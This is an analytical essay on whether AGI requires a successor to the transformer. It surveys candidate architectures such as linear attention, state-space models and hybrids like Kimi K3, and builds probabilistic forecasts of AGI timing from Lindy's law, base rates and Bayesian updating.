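Nearly everyone in this debate has money or reputation at stake. By the time of Sutskever's interview, SSI had raised $3 billion and had no product. Investors would have little reason to fund it if they thought OpenAI's present methods were sufficient. Patel challenged him with estimates that OpenAI alone spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that larger companies spread their compute over many products and projects, and that testing a different idea doesn't take the largest computer. He noted that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, though Patel objected that someone still had to show that the design worked at larger scales.

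LeCun now has a company to promote too, but he argued for this kind of architecture for decades before founding it. Two-thirds of the AAAI sample were academics, who mostly can't afford the largest training runs and so have some reason to hope that ideas matter more than scale.

The financial interests on the other side are much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to current models and need investors to pay for more data centers. Sutskever thinks companies like scaling because spending on compute and data reliably gives a better model, while spending on research may produce nothing. If he is right, companies would favor scaling whether or not it leads to AGI.

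Hassabis's middle position also suits Google, whose large research staff he describes as an advantage because the company can pursue scaling and new ideas at once. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Altman's bet is partly such a statement, since a new architecture could make OpenAI's lead in the current one less valuable, but he also has models to sell to the people looking for a new architecture.

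## What could replace the transformer, and how soon

If Altman is right that some architecture would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, that architecture may resemble a design researchers are already testing. Most of these designs address a problem with standard (or full) attention, which needs more memory and computation per word as a text gets longer.

### Designs with a fixed-size memory

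Linear attention makes a small change to the formula. Standard attention applies the softmax function to the scores, which forces the network to compute each score separately. Without softmax, the output at position t is the sum of (q_t · k_i) v_i over the positions i up to t, and the network can regroup the multiplication. As it reads, it adds the products of values and keys to a single table S,

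S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ,

and multiplies S_t by the query q_t to get the output. The table stays the same size however long the text is. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the table holds 16,384 numbers. Full attention would store 256 million after a million tokens.

The drawback is that all the tokens share one table, so their information gets mixed together. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention performs about as well as standard attention on most tasks but worse on retrieval, finding a particular item earlier in the text. Newer versions manage the table more carefully. DeltaNet, for example, removes what the table already holds under a key before writing the new value there.

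State-space models get to a similar place from control engineering. They keep a hidden state h and update it by

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,

where x_t is the current input and A and B are tables of numbers. This looks like an LSTM, but the update has no nonlinear function between steps, so a chip can work on many positions at once during training. Mamba, the best-known model of this type, also varies the update with the input, which lets it skip over unimportant words. RWKV and xLSTM are recurrent networks redesigned with similar aims.

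The evidence for dropping attention entirely comes from fairly small models. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Mamba, RWKV and a related design called Hyena have all had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the Mamba and Hyena language models were trained on passages of at most about 2,000 tokens.

*What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) compares seven such designs under the same conditions. The researchers took small trained transformers, replaced the attention with each design in turn, and trained the resulting models on 3 billion tokens. At about 140 million parameters, xLSTM recovered 92.6 percent of the original model's average score, a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI recovered 90.2 percent, and plain linear attention recovered 73.2 percent. At the two larger sizes, Moonshot's design recovered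 about 82 percent and dropped from second place to fourth and then sixth. The test used passages of only 512 tokens, which is too short to show the benefit of a fixed-size memory. A design that does poorly when swapped into a trained transformer might also still do well if trained from scratch.

### Latent reasoning and text diffusion

A latent-reasoning model would work through a problem in its internal numbers instead of writing out a chain of thought, for example by running the same layers several times before producing a word. Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the startup Pathway, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that chain of thought is glued on top of the transformer. She considers the transformer badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. She is selling an alternative, and the Pathway model they discussed has only 150 million parameters.

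Her complaint has some independent support. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Google DeepMind paper on the transformer's difficulty tracking a changing situation. A transformer can look back at everything in a conversation and still give contradictory hints in a number-guessing game, because it keeps no running record of the current state. Written reasoning partly makes up for this but uses many extra tokens.

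Instead of writing tokens in order, a text diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and fills in or revises many positions at once, over several rounds. The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* names LLaDA, Gemini Diffusion and Mercury as the leading examples. A diffusion model might finish 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds, while a normal language model takes 1,000 steps, but each round has to process the whole passage.

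In a diffusion model, the network that fills in the blanks can be a transformer, so diffusion isn't exactly a rival to the transformer. The same is true of LeCun's JEPA. A breakthrough in diffusion would replace next-word prediction but could keep the transformer.

### Hybrids

The alternatives that have got closest to the frontier keep some full attention. A hybrid uses it in some layers and a cheaper mechanism in the others. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) writes the output of each layer as

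m × (full attention) + (1 − m) × (linear attention),

where m is 1 in the layers that keep full attention and 0 elsewhere. A network of 32 layers with eight full ones has about 10.5 million possible arrangements, so it isn't practical to train them all and pick the best.

*Every Attention Matters* has the most useful comparison on scale. It fitted scaling laws to hybrid networks built from groups of layers, each with several linear-attention layers followed by one standard-attention layer, and varied the group size. The hybrids consistently reached a lower loss than pure standard attention for the same training compute. A ratio of seven linear layers to one standard layer worked well at high compute, and the larger of the paper's two models uses it.

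*Kimi Linear* went further and claimed the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Like *Every Attention Matters*, it reports developers' tests of their own design, in this case by Moonshot's Kimi Team.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep some full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies a task in which each lookup depends on the one before, such as finding a person's employer, then the employer's city, then the city's mayor. Linear layers add very little on this task, even when there are exponentially more of them than full-attention layers. The proof covers one kind of problem, but it suggests that hybrids could be a lasting design rather than just a step toward dropping full attention.

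The largest published example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), almost 190 times the 15-billion-parameter limit of the attention-free models. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, 24 of its 93 layers use full attention: every fourth layer and the last. The others use Kimi Delta Attention, apparently the design that came sixth in the conversion test.

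CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since pulled ahead. K3's score is good evidence that a model can come close to the frontier with most of its full attention replaced. It doesn't show how much the replacement helped, since K3 also differed from its competitors in size, data and training.

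Because only a quarter of K3's layers store keys and values for every token, the memory needed for keys and values on a long text falls by almost three-quarters. A hybrid reduces the computation for attention by a constant factor but doesn't change how it grows with length, so doubling the text still quadruples the comparisons in those 24 layers. The published case for hybrids is mostly that they process long texts with less computation and memory, with some reduction in loss. That improvement is much smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

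Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also mix full attention with layers that need less computation. In some of these layers, each token attends only to nearby tokens. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the architectures of their leading 2026 models. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss show that Google and OpenAI can build mixed designs, but outsiders don't know whether Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra uses one, or a more unusual design.

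### A wager on the transformer's survival

The researchers Jonathan Frankle, then of Harvard, and Sasha Rush, then of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, have a bet on whether transformers will still be state of the art on 1 January 2027. Frankle says they will, and Rush says they won't. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market where people bet play money on the outcome, reproduces the proposition they are betting on, which is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on that date.

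Rush took his side partly because S4, an early state-space model, was doing well on some tasks. By October 2022 he expected to lose. He said on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022) that he had recently reviewed five years of work on the transformer for a talk and found no important changes to its core structure.

Forecasts on two nearly identical questions differ by a surprising 34 points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98 percent in November 2025, with 19 forecasters, up from 90 percent that September. Manifold's traders gave 64 percent in April 2026, up from 56 percent the previous August. The gap seems too big to come from different beliefs about the technology. Some of it may come from thin trading in a play-money market, but more of it probably comes from doubt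 about how a judge would rule, because the proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like".

Traders asked early on which models would count as transformers. One asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes transformer and Mamba layers. Another said he had asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and that Rush counts them as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Rush wasn't sure about diffusion models built on attention and said he would have to ask Frankle.

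Kimi K3 shows how much rests on the definition.

| What makes a model a transformer | Is Kimi K3 one? |
|---|---|
| It has some full attention | Yes, in 24 layers |
| Most of its layers use full attention | No, 24 of 93 do |
| Most of its layers use attention of some kind, linear included | Yes, all 93 do |

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses roughly the third definition. Under that definition, many state-space models could also count as transformers, because they can be rewritten as a kind of linear attention. Rush could then lose the bet even if he were right that state-space ideas would take over.

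We would learn little about breakthroughs from even a clear ruling on the wager, because it is about how closely a design resembles the transformer, not how large a gain it brings. A design could keep nearly every part of the transformer and need a hundredth of the compute, or it could keep none of them and perform slightly worse.

### Why a successor could be missed or delayed

A design that is better at large scale may look worse in small experiments. Suppose a new design's compute-equivalent gain over the transformer grows as C^0.25, where C is compute, and the two break even at 10¹⁸ operations. In a test with 10¹⁶ operations, the new design needs about three times as much compute as the transformer, so a researcher might reasonably drop it. Yet it would have been 10 times as efficient at 10²² operations and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁶.

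The opposite mistake, trusting a method because it works on a small model, is also common. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, has said that such an improvement may fail in the largest training run, and that several tricks that each work alone may not work together. Nobody can repeat an experiment at that scale, so researchers have to argue from a single result about which part caused it.

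This makes companies careful about changing architectures. Rush said a very large model takes years of planning, from collecting the compute to building the systems, so he expected people to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. One Manifold trader bet on the transformer for the same reason, saying he would be surprised if a laboratory spent that much on something new.

Chips and software add to the delay. Rush described a loop in which engineers build hardware to suit the transformer because it works well, which makes it work even better and makes alternatives harder to explore. A design that needs only a third as many operations as the transformer would still take a third longer to train if it kept the chips 10 percent busy and the transformer kept them 40 percent busy.

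Lock-in has limits, though. Researchers can adapt rival designs to existing hardware, as the Kimi Team did with an algorithm that processes text in chunks suited to current chips. They can also convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of starting again, which makes a trial much cheaper. Both routes favour designs fairly close to the transformer, because a radically different network would have no trained model to convert and might have no fast software to run it.

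### Why more compute makes one easier to find

Forethought argues that rising compute should eventually expose an improvement whose benefit grows with scale. A new design usually competes at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning the old one. Poor tuning can cancel out the new design's advantage at small scale, but the advantage may be large enough at greater scale to show anyway. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a terrible first version would clearly beat the LSTM, because it might be 100 times better, while a good version would be 1,000 times better.

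The same happens in the C^0.25 example. If bad tuning costs the new design a factor of 5, it loses at 10²⁰ operations, where its potential gain is only about 3. At 10²⁴ the potential gain is 32, and the badly tuned version wins by a factor of 6. A company whose largest run uses 10²⁶ operations could do the 10²⁴ test with 1 percent of that run's compute, but nobody could have done it in 2017.

This is a good argument about improvements that grow with scale, but someone still has to run the test, and laboratories may have better uses for the chips. One trader left the "no" side of the wager because he thought researchers were giving up on new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning.

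OpenAI, at least, is investing in the search. In June 2026 it hired Shazeer from Google, where he co-led the Gemini models. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* cites OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that Shazeer will lead the company's research on AI architecture. The Chinese report on his move presents it as the start of a search for what comes after the transformer. That may be too strong, because Shazeer also did much of the early work on mixture of experts, and he could spend his time in the new role on refinements of that kind.

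### Estimating the wait with Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated how long it will take to replace the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the transformer at a random point in its period of dominance.

Let a be the number of years the reign has lasted and R the number it has left. If the moment is random, the fraction already over, a/(a + R), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The reign ends within t years if R is at most t, which is the same as that fraction being at least a/(a + t). So

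P(R ≤ t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of a successor within t years is t/(9 + t). That is 25 percent for three years, 36 percent for five, 50 percent for nine and 75 percent for 27. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, 16 replaces 9 in the formula, and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years.

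Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25 percent chance that one will arrive within three years.

The formula assumes that people ask about the transformer's successor at random moments, which they don't. The starting date is also debatable. Counting from 2020, when GPT-3 showed what a very large transformer could do, raises the five-year figure from 36 to 45 percent.

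### What to count

Another approach assumes that large advances arrive at a constant average rate. If there were n of them in the last T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−nt/T).

The result then depends entirely on n and T. The table uses the advances on Alexander's list, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024.

| Method | Advances counted | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
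|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 1 in 70 years | The transformer alone, since the 1950s | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Constant rate, 1 in 16 years | The transformer alone, since 2010 | 17% | 27% | 46% |
| Lindy's law | The transformer, nine years ago | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Constant rate, 2 in 16 years | Deep learning and the transformer | 31% | 46% | 71% |
| Constant rate, 4 in 16 years | Also chatbot training and reasoning | 53% | 71% | 92% |

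The chance of another breakthrough within five years ranges from 7 to 71 percent, although every row uses the same history. People can get the wait they already expect by choosing what to count and when to start. Counting only the transformer and starting in the 1950s gives a long wait, while counting every new training stage since 2010 gives a short one.

The 7 percent figure is probably too low. For most of those 70 years the field was tiny and its computers were very weak, and the count leaves out deep learning, which made the transformer possible. The figure is also very uncertain because it is based on one event in 70 years. The 90 percent confidence interval for the five-year chance runs from 0.4 to 29 percent.

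The 71 percent figure is probably too high for a breakthrough of the transformer's size, because reasoning training was a borderline case and training on human feedback mainly made models easier to use. But the higher rate is appropriate for someone who would accept another advance like those two as the last one needed for AGI.

Two advances in 16 years is a more reasonable count, but it overstates the rate because the period starts in the year of the first advance. Leaving that advance out gives the row with one advance, where the five-year chance is 27 percent. About a third therefore seems fair before any corrections. Lindy's law gives a similar figure, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates depend on the date of the same paper.

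### Corrections for effort and difficulty

If advances arrive at a constant rate of one every 16 years, the chance of another within five years is 27 percent. But AI research has been growing quickly. If the rate rose in proportion to the amount of research, and research grew by 20 percent a year, the chance would be 40 percent. If research stayed level and ideas became 20 percent harder to find each year, it would be 19 percent. If research grew and ideas became harder to find at these same rates, the two effects would cancel out and the chance would stay at 27 percent.

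Alexander thinks something like the last case is normal, with growing numbers of researchers making up for ideas getting harder to find. He expects AI to do better because the field has grown unusually fast, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. This is plausible, but most of the new researchers could be working on data, products and reinforcement learning, in which case the effort going into new architectures has grown much less than the field as a whole.

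AI-run research, like adding researchers, would raise the rate of transformer-scale breakthroughs. If it doubled that rate immediately, the chance of one within five years would be 46 percent instead of 27. It should help most with inventing designs and running small tests. It helps less with the expensive step of testing whether a design works at full scale, since an AI system needs as much compute for that as a person does.

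Alexander also expects laboratories to search harder for a new paradigm if they need one. While scaling still works, switching is an unnecessary risk. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have and make progress again after a few months of confusion. That sounds optimistic, because small tests are unreliable and large ones take a long time. But he has a point that past rates may understate what a well-funded industry could do if it needed a replacement.

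### From invention to use

A successor also has to be scaled up before it matters. The transformer paper appeared in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. If the next architecture also took five years to reach the public, one invented in 2029 would arrive in 2034.

Alexander expects a shorter lag, because most of those five years went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. The growth in training compute supports his view. Training the larger model in the transformer paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, more than 10,000 times as many. A company convinced of a new design today could use more compute in its first serious training run than GPT-3 took.

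Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* in October 2025 and nine months later released K3, which uses the same kind of attention. That lag is about as short as one could hope for, because the new layers fit into an otherwise familiar network. With a less familiar design, engineers would have to write fast software, find good settings, and work out again how to do reinforcement learning and run the model cheaply for millions of users. For such a design, a lag of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

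The lag between invention and wide use makes a big difference to short forecasts. Lindy's law gives a 36 percent chance that someone invents a successor within five years. If wide adoption then takes two years, the invention has to come within three, and the chance that a successor is in wide use within five years falls to 25 percent. With a five-year lag, like the transformer's, that chance would be close to zero.

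The transformer's successor may already exist. Rush was working on machine translation in 2017 and saw at once that the transformer was useful there, but he says he couldn't have foreseen how important it would become elsewhere. Someone who applied Lindy's law in early 2018 to the LSTM, which dates from 1997, would have estimated an even chance of a successor by 2039, although the transformer had been published more than six months earlier.

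## How a forecast should weigh the two possibilities

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs another breakthrough can still use a mixture forecast to estimate the chance that it arrives by a given date. The forecaster estimates that chance first assuming that present methods are enough, then assuming that they aren't, and averages the two, weighting each by how likely its assumption is. The forecaster has to average probabilities rather than dates. If AGI is five years away in one case and 35 in the other, an equally weighted average of the dates is 20 years, which is off by 15 years in both cases.

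### A ten-year example

Let p be the probability that present methods suffice. The other inputs below are illustrative.

- If present methods suffice, AGI arrives within ten years with probability 0.8. The remaining 0.2 allows for shortages of money, chips or power.
- If they don't, someone must invent a transformer-scale successor within eight years, which leaves two years to scale it up. Lindy's law puts the chance of that at 8/(9 + 8), or 0.47.
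- The new method then leads to AGI in the time left with probability 0.8. It might also supply the wrong ability, or take too long to train.

When present methods fall short, the chance of AGI in time is therefore 0.47 × 0.8, or 0.38, and the whole forecast is

P(AGI within ten years) = 0.8p + 0.38(1 − p).

The table also shows the result for two other estimates of how often breakthroughs come.

| p | Lindy's law | One breakthrough per 70 years | Two per 16 years |
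|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

A sceptic might put the probability p that present methods suffice at 0.2, and an optimist might put it at 0.8. If both use Lindy's law to estimate the chance of a breakthrough, their forecasts differ by only about 25 percentage points, because the sceptic thinks a breakthrough could well come in time. If both instead assume that breakthroughs come once in 70 years, their forecasts differ by 43 points. The rarer a forecaster thinks breakthroughs are, the more the forecast depends on p.

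The first 0.8 gets less attention than p, but it can matter as much. Lowering it to 0.5 reduces the middle forecast from 0.59 to 0.44, the same drop that comes from replacing Lindy's law with a rate of one breakthrough per 70 years. A forecaster could be sure that present methods work and still expect a long wait because they expect compute to stop growing.

### If AGI needs two breakthroughs

Hassabis has spoken of "one or two" missing breakthroughs, and the second one makes a large difference. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate that nobody knows, and Lindy's law describes our uncertainty about it. The chance of at least n of them within t years is then

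(t / (9 + t))ⁿ,

which for two breakthroughs in eight years is 0.47², or 0.22. If we knew the rate exactly, and it gave the same 0.47 chance of one breakthrough, the chance of two would be only 0.13. The unknown rate gives a higher figure because an early first breakthrough would be a sign that they come often.

With p at 0.5, requiring two breakthroughs instead of one lowers the ten-year forecast from 0.59 to 0.49, or to 0.45 if the rate is known. A forecaster who is unsure how many breakthroughs are missing can assign weights of 0.5 to none, 0.3 to one and 0.2 to two, which gives a forecast of 0.55.

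All of this assumes that each breakthrough supplies one missing ability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* shows how much a forecast can depend on this assumption. It reaches its figure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of required steps, including a 40 percent chance of a new kind of reinforcement learning. A critic replied that AI with human-like learning could learn most physical skills in about ten years, as people do, so one advance would achieve several of the steps.

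The objection applies to any long chain of requirements. Ten independent steps with an 80 percent chance each have an 11 percent chance of all succeeding. But if success at one step makes the others more likely, the combined chance can be far higher. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the two-breakthrough example, a single advance that supplied both abilities would raise the chance from 0.22 to 0.47.

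### Choosing p and updating it

Nobody can measure p directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 52.4 percent think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent think current methods are enough and 26.2 percent think they might be. Counting each "might be" as half gives a p of about 0.33 and a ten-year forecast of 0.52. This conversion is crude because the sample is small and the share of people who hold an opinion is not the probability that it is true.

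About two-thirds of the surveyed researchers said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4 percent said a breakthrough is still needed. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 19 of the 103 researchers must have given both answers, though some may not have considered them together. These researchers evidently don't think the need for a breakthrough implies a long delay.

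Whatever p a forecaster starts with, new evidence should change it by Bayes' rule:

new p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where a is the chance of seeing the evidence if present methods suffice and b is the chance of seeing it if they don't. Suppose AI improves on trend for two more years, and a forecaster had given that a chance of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Then p rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. If the trend breaks instead, p falls to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. The bad news moves p further because the forecaster thought it less likely.

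The forecast for AGI moves less than p does. After two years without a breakthrough, six of the original eight years remain, and the transformer has been dominant for eleven years instead of nine. Lindy's law now gives a 6/17, or 0.35, chance of a breakthrough in the remaining six years. The chance of AGI by the original deadline rises from 0.59 to 0.62, whereas the change in p alone would have raised it to 0.65.

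#### Where the likelihoods come from

Only the ratio of a to b matters, and b is much harder to justify. It is the chance that progress stays on trend for two years even though present methods will eventually fall short. If a is 0.9 and p starts at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Chance of two years on trend if methods fall short | New p |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 |
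| 0.9 | 0.50 |

Setting b to 0.5 makes sense for someone who thinks present methods will hit a ceiling at some point in the next four years, with every moment equally likely. If the period is ten years instead, b is 0.8 and p rises only to 0.53.

A missing ability might also have no effect on the trend. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, includes a "Progress Continues" scenario in which AI systems in 2030 can do professional work that takes a person a month, but still can't learn continually the way people do. In a variant called "Forgetful AI", planning, creativity and vision improve while memory and learning lag behind.

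If futures like these are plausible, b should be well above 0.5 for most existing tests, and two more years of good results on them would be weak evidence about whether present methods are enough. A forecaster who raises p to 0.64 because of benchmark scores should be able to explain why a missing ability would have lowered those scores.

Forecasters also have to define "present methods" in advance. Otherwise, both sides could count the next new training stage as evidence for their view, as they can with reasoning training.

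Recent progress has also exceeded many forecasts of the trend itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own "continuation of trend" forecast to the end of 2026 was also too low.

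This is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but less clearly a reason to raise p. Todd argued in 2025 that four existing sources of progress, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, which supports compounding. But progress was also fast, and a forecaster could respond to that by raising the chance that either route succeeds in time.

Hassabis seems to have changed his mind in roughly that way. According to Tom's Guide, he brought his estimate forward in October 2026 partly because of progress with AI agents, six months after listing several unsolved problems. (He also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, so his dates may not be purely forecasts.)

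### Whether extrapolation works in either case

Scott Alexander thinks forecasters may not need to weigh the two possibilities at all. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the best forecast is to extrapolate from the scaling of current language models, and that this may work even if they can't reach AGI. One reason is that a new paradigm might arrive soon enough that waiting for it would cause little delay. Another is that new paradigms have in the past let scaling continue after the old one stopped turning compute into results efficiently, so the next one will most likely start where language models stop and progress at the same rate.

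A long trend in AI already contains past breakthroughs, so anyone who extends it is assuming that more will come. Someone extrapolating from 2012 to 2024 didn't need to predict the transformer specifically.

But the argument works much better for a trend made of many small advances than for one dominated by a single large one. Suppose that over the last ten years refinements improved a technology tenfold and new methods improved it a hundredfold, for a combined 1,000-fold gain. Suppose also that new methods keep arriving at the same average rate over the next ten years, but the number that arrive is random.

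| What the hundredfold gain consisted of | Likely total gain in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 20 advances of about 1.26× each | Usually between 360× and 2,800× |
| One advance of 100× | 10× (37% chance), 1,000× (37%) or at least 100,000× (26%) |

Extrapolating to 1,000 is a good forecast in the first row, but in the second it is usually wrong by a factor of at least 100. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the transformer, so on their account the history of training efficiency looks more like the second row. Overall capability is closer to the first, since it also depends on compute, data and post-training.

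Alexander expects a successor to take over after only a "few months of confusion," which is also hard to reconcile with his use of Lindy's law. Suppose language models stop improving three years from now. Lindy's law gives only a 25 percent chance that anyone will have invented a transformer-scale successor by then. In the other 75 percent of cases, the median further wait is 12 years, because the transformer would by then have been dominant for 12 years.

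Someone who expects a successor to the transformer soon can argue that Lindy's law gives only an upper limit on the wait, or that the successor already exists among ideas that laboratories haven't tried to scale up. Either could be right, but the second is a specific claim about unused ideas, and smooth past trends don't establish it.

In other technologies, some long trends have continued and others have stopped. Hobbs and colleagues cite Moore's law as a trend that continued for decades and the speed of passenger aircraft as one that stopped. Aircraft speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. The switch from propellers to jets had extended the trend, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and no later method made faster travel practical. An observer in 1960 who assumed that a new paradigm would continue the trend after the jet would have been wrong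 for more than 60 years.

Extrapolation is still a sensible default for two or three years, because there is little time for a ceiling to appear. Over ten years, it assumes either that p is high or that the handover will be quick. A mixture forecast is better here because it requires the forecaster to state which of these they are assuming.

### When a breakthrough beats the trend

A new method could also speed up progress, not just sustain it. Hobbs and colleagues mention DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced older ones.

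The ten-year example leaves this out because it assumes a breakthrough helps only when present methods fall short. Suppose a breakthrough that wasn't necessary would still raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 0.8 to 0.95. The probability for the branch where present methods suffice becomes 0.47 × 0.95 + 0.53 × 0.8, or 0.87, and with p at 0.5 the total rises from 0.59 to 0.62. The change is small because the probability in that branch was already high. An unnecessary breakthrough affects the date of AGI more than the ten-year probability.

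Suppose an index of AI capability rises 15 points a year and AGI is 90 points away. At that rate, AGI arrives in six years. If a breakthrough after two years raises the rate to 20 points a year, AGI arrives in five years. If the breakthrough also causes an immediate jump of 15 points, AGI arrives in four and a quarter years. If the improvement grew with scale, the gap between the old and new trends would keep widening as compute grew.

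AI-run research could find refinements faster and also make a successor to the transformer more likely. A forecaster who assumes that it doubles the pace of refinement but doesn't shorten the wait for a breakthrough needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that refinements are easier to test.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising a training program, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A feedback loop could accelerate only the narrow ones. They also distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, because slow adoption or regulation may lead companies to keep employing people. A surge in scores on AI-research tasks would therefore justify a smaller change in the AGI forecast than an equal surge across many kinds of work.

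### Errors in weighing

Historical lags mostly measure how long technologies took to spread, so they are a poor guide to when AI will reach a given capability. For example, adding computing's 25-year lag to the release of ChatGPT gives 2047. That could be a rough guess at when today's AI will have its largest economic effect, but it isn't an estimate of when AGI will exist.

Another mistake is to count a breakthrough twice. In the earlier example, the 1,000-fold gain combined a tenfold gain from refinements with a hundredfold gain from one new method. One more such breakthrough and ten more years of refinement would give another 1,000-fold gain. A forecaster who projects that gain and then multiplies it by 100 to account for a breakthrough gets 100,000. The opposite mistake is to treat the 1,000-fold projection as proof that refinement alone will be enough.

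Scenarios can also overlap, although people treat them as exclusive. A breakthrough can happen whether or not present methods suffice. The same technology may be enough for Amodei's country of geniuses but not for Hassabis's AGI, so p has no fixed value until the forecaster chooses a target. One scenario can also follow another. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, warns that the future may combine elements from all of its scenarios.

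Choosing the reference class after seeing the result is the easiest error to hide. With p at 0.5, the five methods in the earlier comparison of waiting times give ten-year forecasts from 0.44 to 0.75. Choosing a reference class before calculating, or averaging over several, is safer. Weighting all five equally puts the chance of a breakthrough within eight years at 0.49 and the total forecast at 0.60.

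### From capability to economic effect

To get from a forecast of AGI to a forecast of economic change, we need to add a diffusion lag, the time AGI takes to spread through the economy. If the lag is L years, a large effect within ten years requires AGI within 10 − L years, so we also need probabilities for the earlier years. For simplicity, suppose that if present methods suffice, the 0.8 chance is spread evenly over the ten years. The breakthrough branch still needs two years for scaling up, and p is 0.5.

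| Lag after AGI | AGI must arrive within | Chance of a large economic effect within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 0.59 |
| 2 years | 8 years | 0.48 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 0 years | 0 |

In the five-year row, for instance, present methods deliver AGI in time with probability 0.4. A breakthrough would have to come within three years, with probability 0.25, and then succeed, so that branch gives 0.2. The average of the two branches is 0.30. Someone who gives equal weight to lags of two, five and ten years gets 0.26, less than half the chance of AGI itself.

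Two people can therefore agree that AGI is more likely than not within ten years and still expect very different economies in 2036. If the lag were 17 years, two-thirds as long as computing's, the 0.59 chance would apply to the economy of 2053.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about the economy, since the lag in the example starts only when AGI arrives. Firms are already reorganising around weaker systems, and some of that work will carry over. Large effects could also come before AGI if a system that can do half of office work spreads widely. And AGI could do some of the reorganising itself.

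### Published forecasts in 2026

The main published forecasts mostly leave p implicit, and they predict different things.

#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, uses the Automated Coder as its headline milestone. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

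In August, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that averages three methods of estimating when the milestone will arrive. The methods extrapolate METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A simple version of the last method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone around May 2028.

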